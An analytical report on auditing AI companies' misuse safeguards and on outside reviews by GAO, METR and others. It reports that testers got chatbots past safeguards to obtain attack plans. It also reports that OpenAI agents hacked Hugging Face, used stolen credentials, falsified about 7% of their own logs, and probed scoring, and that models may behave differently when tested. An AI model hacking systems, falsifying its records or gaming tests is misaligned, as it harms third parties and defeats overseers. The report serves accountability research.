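Comparing the two sets of data is a good test of whether records are complete, but both sets came from OpenAI. The comparison wouldn't reveal an event that a company had removed from both. Records held by someone else, such as the reports that NCMEC receives, are a better check.

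### Repeating the work and planting cases

An outside auditor can use re-performance, the strongest test in financial auditing, which means repeating the company's work and comparing the results. The auditor can rerun a sample of the company's safety tests and compare the scores, or give old case files to independent experts who decide them without seeing the original decisions. If the experts would have referred ten cases to the police and the company referred two, the difference needs an explanation. The experts may be wrong, so the auditor should have two of them judge each case independently.

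An auditor learns little from a rerun if the tested system differs from the one customers use. A looser filter threshold, a new tool or a change in which model answers certain users can alter the risk without anyone retraining a model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop statistical signatures to check whether the model they examined is the one the company has deployed.

The auditor tests the reviewers separately from the classifier by putting invented cases into their queue. Some might contain clear threats, some ambiguous ones, and some harmless material such as a draft of a crime novel. One or two people at the company need to know which cases are invented, so they can stop them from reaching the police and remove them from the statistics afterwards. The cases have to look real, or the reviewers will recognise them and take special care. Old cases with the details changed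 would probably be more convincing than ones made up from scratch.

### Covert tests from ordinary accounts

In a covert test, a tester signs up as an ordinary customer and acts like someone with bad intentions, and nobody at the company knows it's a test. The tester records whether the model refuses, how long the account stays open, and whether they can return after a ban. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, used covert testers to obtain attack plans from popular chatbots (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*). GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

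Most outside evaluators use a special API, a connection provided by the company that lets their software send requests straight to a model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as stating that external evaluations of its models use "zero-data-retention settings". With these settings, Anthropic doesn't store the test questions, so it can't train on them.

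The same arrangement makes it impossible to test account monitoring. If the company stores no conversations, its staff have no history and can't link one suspicious request to the next. They also know who the tester is and expect harmful requests, so they have no reason to ban the account. A tester could send 10,000 requests for help with fraud without being banned, and the result wouldn't show whether the company's monitoring catches real fraudsters.

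An auditor therefore needs both methods, with different questions for each. Secret questions that the auditor wants to reuse should go through the special API. The company logs questions sent from an ordinary account, so the auditor should assume that those are no longer secret.

Covert tests also need enough accounts. If a company catches 14 of 20 covert testers, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 46% to 88%, which is too wide to tell a mediocre system from a good one. If it catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%. Some accounts should belong to people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as fraud researchers, to show how often the company bans the wrong people.

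Covert testers can't lawfully create child sexual abuse material or defraud a real victim, so for these harms the auditor has to rely more on tracing past cases.

### Protecting the tester

A covert tester deliberately breaks the usage policy, so the company can close the tester's account and perhaps every other account the tester's employer has. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that researchers need accounts to study AI systems and that the companies they study can restrict those accounts. The tester may also be sued, or be visited by the police if the test involves pretending to plan a shooting. Unless auditors are protected from these risks, a careful lawyer would advise most private auditors to test only with the company's permission, which would mean the test was no longer covert.

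The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise in law or in a company's terms that people won't be punished for good-faith research. Commenters suggested this to the NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, according to its *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*. Companies can reasonably object that a criminal could claim to be a researcher after getting caught. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting protection to auditors who follow established practice, but this helps only if someone can verify who the auditors are.

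Testers could deposit a sealed plan with a regulator before they start, listing the account names, dates and limits of the test. After a ban or a referral, the regulator could confirm within hours that the account belonged to a tester. Someone who produced a research plan only after an arrest would get no protection.

### What staff say, and whether repairs last

The auditor should interview staff after the sampling, so that the questions can be about real cases. "Why did this case stay open for nine days?" is harder to answer with a rehearsed line than "Do you follow the escalation policy?" The auditor should choose whom to interview, include contractors and night shifts, and keep managers and company lawyers out of the room. In other industries, fear has discouraged people from speaking up. Garment workers often hid violations because they feared losing their jobs, and Boeing's safety representatives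 worried about what would happen if they reported being pressured.

An interview is weak evidence on its own. A reviewer who says that managers routinely overrule the team may be right or may be angry about one case, and the auditor can check the case files to find out. For people who won't risk even a private interview, Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

Finally, the auditor returns to test each repair with new variations of the original problem and draws a fresh sample of cases from after the repair date. If the company in the invented example hires more reviewers and raises the share of timely reviews to 96%, the auditor should check whether reviewers now spend less time on each case. The auditor should also decide when a finding is closed. Any published summary should list the findings still open, since Loblaw could ignore the illegal floors at Rana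 Plaza partly because nobody outside knew about the auditor's photographs.

### What each kind of access can establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main types of access. Three of them concern the model, and the fourth concerns information about how the company built and deployed it:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
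|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends requests and sees the answers | That a particular attack works | That no other attack works, or which component failed |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Weaknesses that are hard to find from answers alone | Problems in the parts that stay hidden |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | How the model stands up to the strongest known attacks, and what it might do without its safety training | Whether staff act on warnings |
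| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details and internal test results | How the company designed its safeguards and what its own tests found | Whether the system in use matches the documents, unless the auditor also tests it |

Black-box tests cannot cover every possible request. They also test the model and its filters together, so an auditor who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a filter. This matters if the company uses the same model elsewhere without the filter.

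Some models can detect tests and may behave more safely during them, which is another reason to look inside. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this could undermine the evidence from a test, so outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. It is mainly concerned about models that deceive people, but a model that refuses more often during tests would also make misuse safeguards look better than they are.

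For misuse prevention, though, deeper access to the model isn't always more informative. An auditor can't learn from a model's weights whether anyone reads the flags, but could find out from the case files and enforcement logs. These records fit best under outside-the-box access, though Casper and colleagues were mainly thinking of information about the model's development and deployment. A covert tester with an ordinary account has the shallowest access but can still discover, for example, that a banned user gets back in within ten minutes.

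Reports should state what access the auditor had, because "We found no way to get help with an attack" is much stronger evidence after months of white-box testing than after a week of typing questions into a chatbot.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into one grade. The main difference between the levels is how much the auditor has to take on trust:

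| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor assumes | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are typical | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
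| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The company may be trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor tests one system through an API, reads the documents provided and interviews a few key people. This can reveal dangerous abilities and basic safeguard failures, but not gaps between documents and practice. The auditor therefore can't tell whether a safeguard works or exists only on paper, and a company that advertises a clean AAL-1 result as proof that its misuse prevention works is overstating the result.

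An audit reaches AAL-2 when the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. The auditor reads escalation logs and decision records, repeats some internal tests, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that the audited model is the deployed one. The audit of flagged accounts described above is roughly at this level. Covert tests would strengthen an audit at any level, because they don't depend on what the company hands over.

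At AAL-3, auditors must have the authority to examine any system or decision, have continuous access to internal communications about safety, and be paid by someone other than the company they audit. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues add logs that reveal tampering, checks built into the hardware, inspections at short notice and several independently selected teams. They had international agreements in mind for AAL-4, such as one between the United States and China, and it would be excessive for checking whether a company bans romance scammers.

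In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year with large investments, but called both dates uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

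From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If these audits go no deeper than AAL-1, the summaries will mostly show that the companies' documents are in order.

If a company refuses to hand something over without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. For example, if the company can't or won't produce the case files for March, the auditor shouldn't assume that the safeguards worked that month.

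### When a finding expires

If findings are to expire when conditions change, as Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor needs a schedule for each one. They suggest a deep review of slow-moving matters once or twice a year. For the flagged accounts, the full schedule might look like this, with expiry periods chosen only for illustration:

| Finding | Expires after | Event that triggers a new review | Automated check |
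|---|---|---|---|
| Managers give written reasons when they overrule reviewers | 12 months | A reorganisation, or a serious incident | An alert when a case closes without a reason |
| Staff review 95% of flags within 24 hours | 6 months | Staff cuts, or a sharp rise in flags | The age of the oldest unread flag |
| The classifier catches most planted cases | 3 months | A new model, classifier or threshold | New planted cases every day |
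| All products use the same classifier | 1 month | A new product or a large customer with special terms | A count of conversations that no classifier checked |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for how much a system must change before it needs another audit. Developers adjust their systems so often that a strict rule would invalidate every finding within days. But if small changes are exempt, a company could gradually weaken a filter without triggering a new audit. A sensible compromise is to measure the total change since the last audit rather than judge each change separately.

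Trusted hardware could help with part of this. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype of a system that lets users verify that they are talking to a model that passed an audit. The system could reveal that a company had swapped in a different model after the audit, but not that it had dismissed its reviewers.

Automated checks can also fail without anyone noticing. If the planted cases always arrive from the same address, the company's system may learn to handle them differently from real ones. A broken monitor looks the same as a day without problems, so the auditor should occasionally cause a small, harmless failure to see whether the alarm goes off.

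### AI as the auditor's assistant

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR thinks it couldn't have done the work in that time without AI.

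The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One missed a lot of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

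A second opinion from the same model is a poor check, because both copies can miss the same things. METR's investigators had better results with facts they could verify independently. For example, they estimated when agents had taken particular actions and compared those estimates with 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. They also read selected passages themselves, but found them hard to interpret without a lot of context. They couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

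Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured AI auditors' errors on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of an agent cheating on its task and about 80% of cases of an agent hiding its abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that these tools are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuitable where someone has to catch nearly every case.

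Suppose 400 of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and an AI auditor catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 320 transcripts that contain misconduct and 480 that don't. Someone who knows both rates can calculate the true total of 400 from the 800 flags, even though the auditor missed 80 cases and most of its flags are wrong.

This fails when misuse is very rare. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 100 of them harmful, the same tool would raise about 500,000 false alarms. If its real false positive rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, it would raise 10,000 more, a hundred times the number of harmful conversations. An auditor could still use the tool to choose which conversations people should read first. The tests covered misbehaving AI agents, so the tool might do better or worse with human fraudsters.

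An auditor who relies on AI should hide cases with known answers among the real ones, and have people read a random sample of what the tool cleared as well as what it flagged. A model from a different company would be a better second check than another copy of the same model. The auditor should also test early whether the model will do the task. Two of Anthropic's models refused to classify the transcripts, so Hall and Thompson couldn't use them, and OpenAI had to switch off some safeguards before METR's agents could work properly.

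### Secrets, privacy, dangerous material and cost

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where buyers inspect confidential files in closed "clean rooms" and the people who see the files take no part in related business decisions. AI auditors could likewise work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, with each person seeing only part of the material. METR agreed to let OpenAI remove non-public information from METR's report, and stated on the first page whether anything important had been left out without a description of the omission, which helps readers judge how much the secrecy limits the report.

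*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, because an evaluation is harder to trust if the company can watch it. In August 2026, Google and several partners tried an arrangement in which the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the test questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

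The pilot used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Both sides approved the software in advance, and the hardware proved what was running. The weights and questions then entered the enclave encrypted, and in one of the two evaluations only the evaluator, a research institute led by Brundage, could decrypt and grade the answers. MINT Research reports that the enclave added less than 5% to the computing cost, and that legal agreements and code reviews were the expensive part.

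This is a promising answer to the trade-secret objection, but it has some large gaps. The pilot tested one of Google's smaller models on a single chip, the evaluators couldn't inspect all of the code, and Google's own services helped verify the proof. An enclave also has no customers or reviewers, so, like the special API, it can't be used to test account monitoring.

User privacy is a harder problem, because tracing a case may mean reading what a real person told a chatbot in confidence. The auditor can reduce the intrusion by reading a few hundred conversations on the company's premises, with names removed and no right to copy anything. Brundage and colleagues also suggest replacing some of the reading with AI-written summaries. But if the company removes the names or produces the summaries, it could also remove evidence, so the auditor should compare a few of the edited conversations and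 summaries with the originals. Planted cases and covert tests don't expose any user's conversations, which is a good reason to use them for as much of the audit as possible.

Some test material is dangerous. A correct answer about how to make a pathogen more contagious could help someone who wants to cause harm, and a working jailbreak could help thousands of such people. Only specialists who need this material should see it, and the company should have time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it publicly. The public report can give the number and severity of successful attacks without printing the requests.

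A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company that just meets the Illinois threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue, and the largest developers a far smaller share. The cost estimates are very uncertain and leave out the time the company's engineers spend answering questions. A small developer with few users could fairly object to paying the same amount. Its auditor could start with a sample of 100 flags and a few dozen covert accounts, and go further only if the results look bad.

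## What have outside reviews of AI companies found, and what changed afterwards?

Outsiders have tried several of these methods on the leading AI developers. Government investigators have posed as customers, a British institute has tested safeguards with a developer's help, and METR's researchers have worked on OpenAI's premises. METR's reviews show what companies let outsiders see and publish, and sometimes what the companies do with the findings. But the reviews concern how models behave on their own and how much AI speeds up research, so they don't show whether a company stops customers from misusing its models.

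### Four chatbots, four attack plans

GAO's covert tests of chatbots came closest to checking misuse prevention as a customer would encounter it. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, requested them. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026, two to each scenario. GAO calls them Platforms A to D in its report, so readers can't tell which company's chatbot produced which plan.

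All four chatbots produced a detailed attack plan in less than 12 hours. Investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews. They consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out. But it didn't test every step, and some details were wrong, including the position of roads on a map (Lichtenberg, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, 2026).

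GAO tested each chatbot only once. Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity, acknowledged that this was not a statistically significant sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one test is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5% on that platform. The four successes together are harder to attribute to luck, because if such an attempt worked half the time on every platform, GAO would have obtained all four plans only about 6% of the time.

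CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers planning violence in hundreds of chatbot tests. Eight of the ten chatbots gave them usable help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). That investigation covered far more conversations than GAO's, but the "eight of ten" figure doesn't show how often each chatbot helped. The eight could include both a chatbot that helped once in 50 conversations and one that helped every time.

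### Did the safeguards fail?

GAO's requests triggered safeguards on every platform. The chatbots refused requests, or the companies removed information or suspended accounts. GAO reported that the testers were then able to "circumvent" these safeguards with common methods, which it withheld from the public report. Walsh was blunter, saying that "those safeguards didn't work", according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic replied that it did not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system.

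Both descriptions fit the same events, and choosing between them depends on what the safeguards were supposed to do. All four chatbots may have passed if they only had to refuse an undisguised request for an attack plan, but they failed if they had to keep a customer using well-known tricks from getting a workable plan within a day. The second requirement is closer to what most people would mean by preventing misuse, so Walsh's description is fair. Safeguards that only slow people down can still reduce harm, but a delay of less than 12 hours is unlikely to discourage someone prepared to build a bomb.

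One company locked GAO's account, but only after its chatbot had provided the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Another platform deleted parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake. The lock came too late to count as a successful filter, but it could still be useful as account monitoring if an employee then reads the conversation and calls the police before anyone gets hurt.

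One of the companies' three objections to the tests was that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have supplied the same material. GAO concedes in its summary that the information wasn't new, but argues that the danger lies in assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. Without a control group, that comparison is an estimate. A better experiment would give similar people the same task, let half use a chatbot and half only a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which tool was used. That would show how much danger the chatbot adds, but it isn't needed to find out whether a company enforces its own ban on helping with violence.

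OpenAI and Google also said, correctly, that GAO had tested older models. GAO tested in spring, dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. Almost any audit will cover older models by the time it comes out. The companies say they have improved their safeguards since, but only a new test could show by how much.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that GAO had used a paid American account. The company said such accounts have a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. This is a weak defence, because an attacker can buy a subscription too. If paying customers face looser checks, the test may have found a gap in coverage.

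GAO gave its findings to the companies that asked for them but made no recommendations, so companies have no specific fixes to report on. Hassan plans at least one hearing early in 2027. She wants to block the release of models that lack adequate safeguards and to require companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement.

### Tests with the developer's help

Government institutes can see much more than GAO's investigators did, if the developer agrees. Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI to test and improve the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses for safety monitoring.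 Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers for similar work.

With this access, the institute can find out which layer let an answer through, whereas GAO could see only that it had received one. But the public can't judge how well the safeguards held from a list of what a company handed over. The results of such joint work are also hard to use as a rating of the safeguards, because finding a flaw before release counts as a success for the project.

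The public learns even less about some American tests. On 5 May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists examine their models before release. Rozen and Godoy, in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, describe this as an expansion of an existing programme. Within a week, the department had removed details of the agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The tests may well improve the models, but outsiders have no results to judge them by.

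Readers also need to check whether the safeguards were on during a test. Institutes often switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous. In one such test of Claude Mythos 5, the British institute had given the model internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the incident and notes that the institute no longer enables internet access as standard. The incident led the tester to change its procedures, but it isn't evidence about Anthropic's misuse safeguards, because they were off.

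### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a long task on their own) broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. No customer had told them to attack anyone, so the incident concerns the models' behaviour and OpenAI's control over its own experiments.

OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the hack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers first visited OpenAI for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, bringing the total to six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it the $400,000 worth of computing credits it used.

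The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scoring worked.

METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified parts of their own record, so that it showed a different command from the one they had run. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but an auditor who relies on a company's logs can't assume that an automatic record is accurate just because no employee has altered it.

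OpenAI set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents in training, a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry and its plans for repairs. OpenAI had a right to redact, but METR could always describe the terms of the arrangement. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI made no other redactions that mattered to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes them.

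METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. When access is voluntary, any reviewer may be a little more polite, even one that takes no fee.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called the investigation's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The criticism is partly fair, because METR had no power to extend the scope and couldn't check whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. But OpenAI expanded the data it shared when METR asked, which made the findings more reliable.

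OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page one. METR's work informed OpenAI's account, but METR didn't see that account beforehand or verify its contents. OpenAI hosted another on-site review in October 2026. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The allegation is unproven, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that an invited reviewer has no right to demand.

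### How Anthropic's risk reports changed

Anthropic publishes long reports in which it argues that the risk of a catastrophe from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several parts of them.

The early reviews led to changes that outsiders could trace, at least in written reports. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. It gave METR an unredacted copy, then a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. A second review covered the risk of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. In May, METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to revise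 the public text.

Such revisions are useful because readers can judge a corrected argument better than a faulty one, but Anthropic could make them without changing the model or its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, led to two further reviews on quite different terms. METR's October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

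Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After they read examples in the internal version, the company's monitoring seemed weaker to them than the public evidence had suggested. The redactions had therefore given the public too favourable a picture, whatever Anthropic's reasons for them.

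For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR judged that the August report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In an accompanying assessment, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

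Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their research. Readers know that something important is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

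On 10 November, five days after METR's review came out, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The review may not have prompted this statement. Anthropic based it on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, whereas METR's finding concerned models from July. The dates don't show whether the review influenced the filing, because Anthropic had the right to redact the review and so presumably read it before the public did. A company preparing to sell shares also has its own legal reasons to disclose such things.

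### Found while preparing the files

The clearest case of an outside review changing what a company did involves transcripts that the reviewers hadn't yet read. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. A contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

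In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff noticed that their scan had missed some. These contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

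Preparing for a sceptical reader evidently made the staff check their own work. The preparation uncovered an incident that embarrassed the company, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to look good. Preparation isn't always a good sign, though, as the garment factories showed. The result of the large search still depends on how well Anthropic's own model read the suspicious transcripts.

Anthropic's August report also disclosed a failure in misuse prevention, in the section on chemical and biological weapons, which METR's October and November reviews didn't cover. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report's security content on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers. It revised its earlier assessment of the risk as a result.

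Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the eleven months are worrying because a company can describe a classifier accurately in every document while part of it isn't working. Daily planted test cases would probably have exposed the gap much sooner, if some of them had gone through the affected route.

### 179 serious findings, 25 documented responses

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, tries to measure how often companies act on what outsiders find, which individual cases can't show. Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on access for auditors, and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026.

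The researchers extracted 1,120 distinct findings, many of which were neutral or favourable, or didn't concern an identifiable model or developer. They classified 211 as adverse results from tests of an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

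Companies may have repaired some of these flaws without announcing it, especially if an announcement would tell attackers where to look. They may also have fixed some in their next model without crediting anyone. So they did not necessarily ignore 86% of serious findings. If they had quietly repaired half of the 154, the share with no repair would fall to 43%. The missing audit reports under New York's hiring law left outsiders with the same uncertainty.

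The count could also make the companies look better than they should. A publicly announced safeguard meets the standard even if attackers get past it a week later, and not every one of the 25 responses has been shown to work in a retest. Several findings may also concern versions of the same weakness, so one thorough repair, or one persistent problem, could affect more than one entry.

The four companies say they have improved their safeguards since the spring. However good those improvements are, they would not count as a specific response to GAO's tests under the study's method unless a company named a particular repair and connected it with GAO's result. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June would probably count, because the company tied its new classifier to a reported technique, but the export controls put much more than its reputation at stake.

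Governments seldom applied such pressure. The study found documented use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse results, and only one of those involved binding action. It recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair and verification, modelled on those for food, drugs, transport and finance. Its figures support the narrower claim that the public usually can't tell whether a company has acted. Finding out how often companies fail to act would require their internal repair records or a retest of each reported flaw.

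### Changes in documents and changes in practice

The changes that followed these reviews differ in kind, and in how firmly the evidence connects them with the review:

| Review | What changed afterwards | Kind of change | Connection with the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's covert tests | The companies say they improved their safeguards | Activity, described only in general terms | Unclear |
| METR's early reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic revised its arguments about risk | Document | Strong |
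| METR's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI shared more transcripts, and drew on METR's work in its own report | Activity and document | Strong |
| METR's request for Anthropic's transcripts | Anthropic found a fourth incident and searched far more widely | Activity | Strong |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | Anthropic said it had met its threshold | Document | Unclear |

None of the changes is a measured reduction in misuse. The strong connections between reviews and later changes all concern model behaviour or research, and all involve METR, which had extended contact with the companies and described the process in detail. For misuse, the public has GAO's four tests and general descriptions of governments' confidential work. None of these reviews followed a sample of flagged customers through a company's case files, where a reviewer might have found a case like the Tumbler Ridge account.

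Outside reviewers' access has improved quickly in some cases. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's misalignment section using a single document, and two weeks later it published a study based on extensive internal data. Anthropic has also announced new terms for independent evaluators, which Jurkovic and colleagues expect to govern future work. But companies still decide what a reviewer can look at. OpenAI excluded its plans for repairs from METR's review, though they were the part most relevant to whether the same thing could happen again.

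Letting a company veto a review is much worse for readers than letting it delete parts and disclose that it did. With a veto, readers may never learn that a critical review existed, and the reviews they do see may be the more favorable ones. If a review notes that important evidence is missing, readers can at least lower their confidence in it. They still can't tell from the note whether that evidence would have made the company look better or worse. In October, the public version of Anthropic's report made its monitoring look better than the unredacted version did.

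Follow-up is the weakest part of the record. GAO set no repair deadlines for the AI companies, unlike the Bangladesh Accord, which set them for factories. GAO could test whether the companies' improvements work without needing anyone's permission. It could buy new subscriptions and run the same two scenarios again, this time with enough accounts to estimate a success rate.

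## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditors?

METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents, but even without payment, an evaluator depends on the developer for access, information and permission to publish.

### How evaluators depend on developers

Developers decide who may examine their models and how, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, explain that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer volunteers for them or commissions and pays for them. The developer controls the terms either way. Some developers have reportedly withheld details about their models or given evaluators very little time. Contracts are usually confidential, and according to Brundage and colleagues, the public sometimes doesn't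 learn who the evaluator was.

Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could cost them access to future models. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control.

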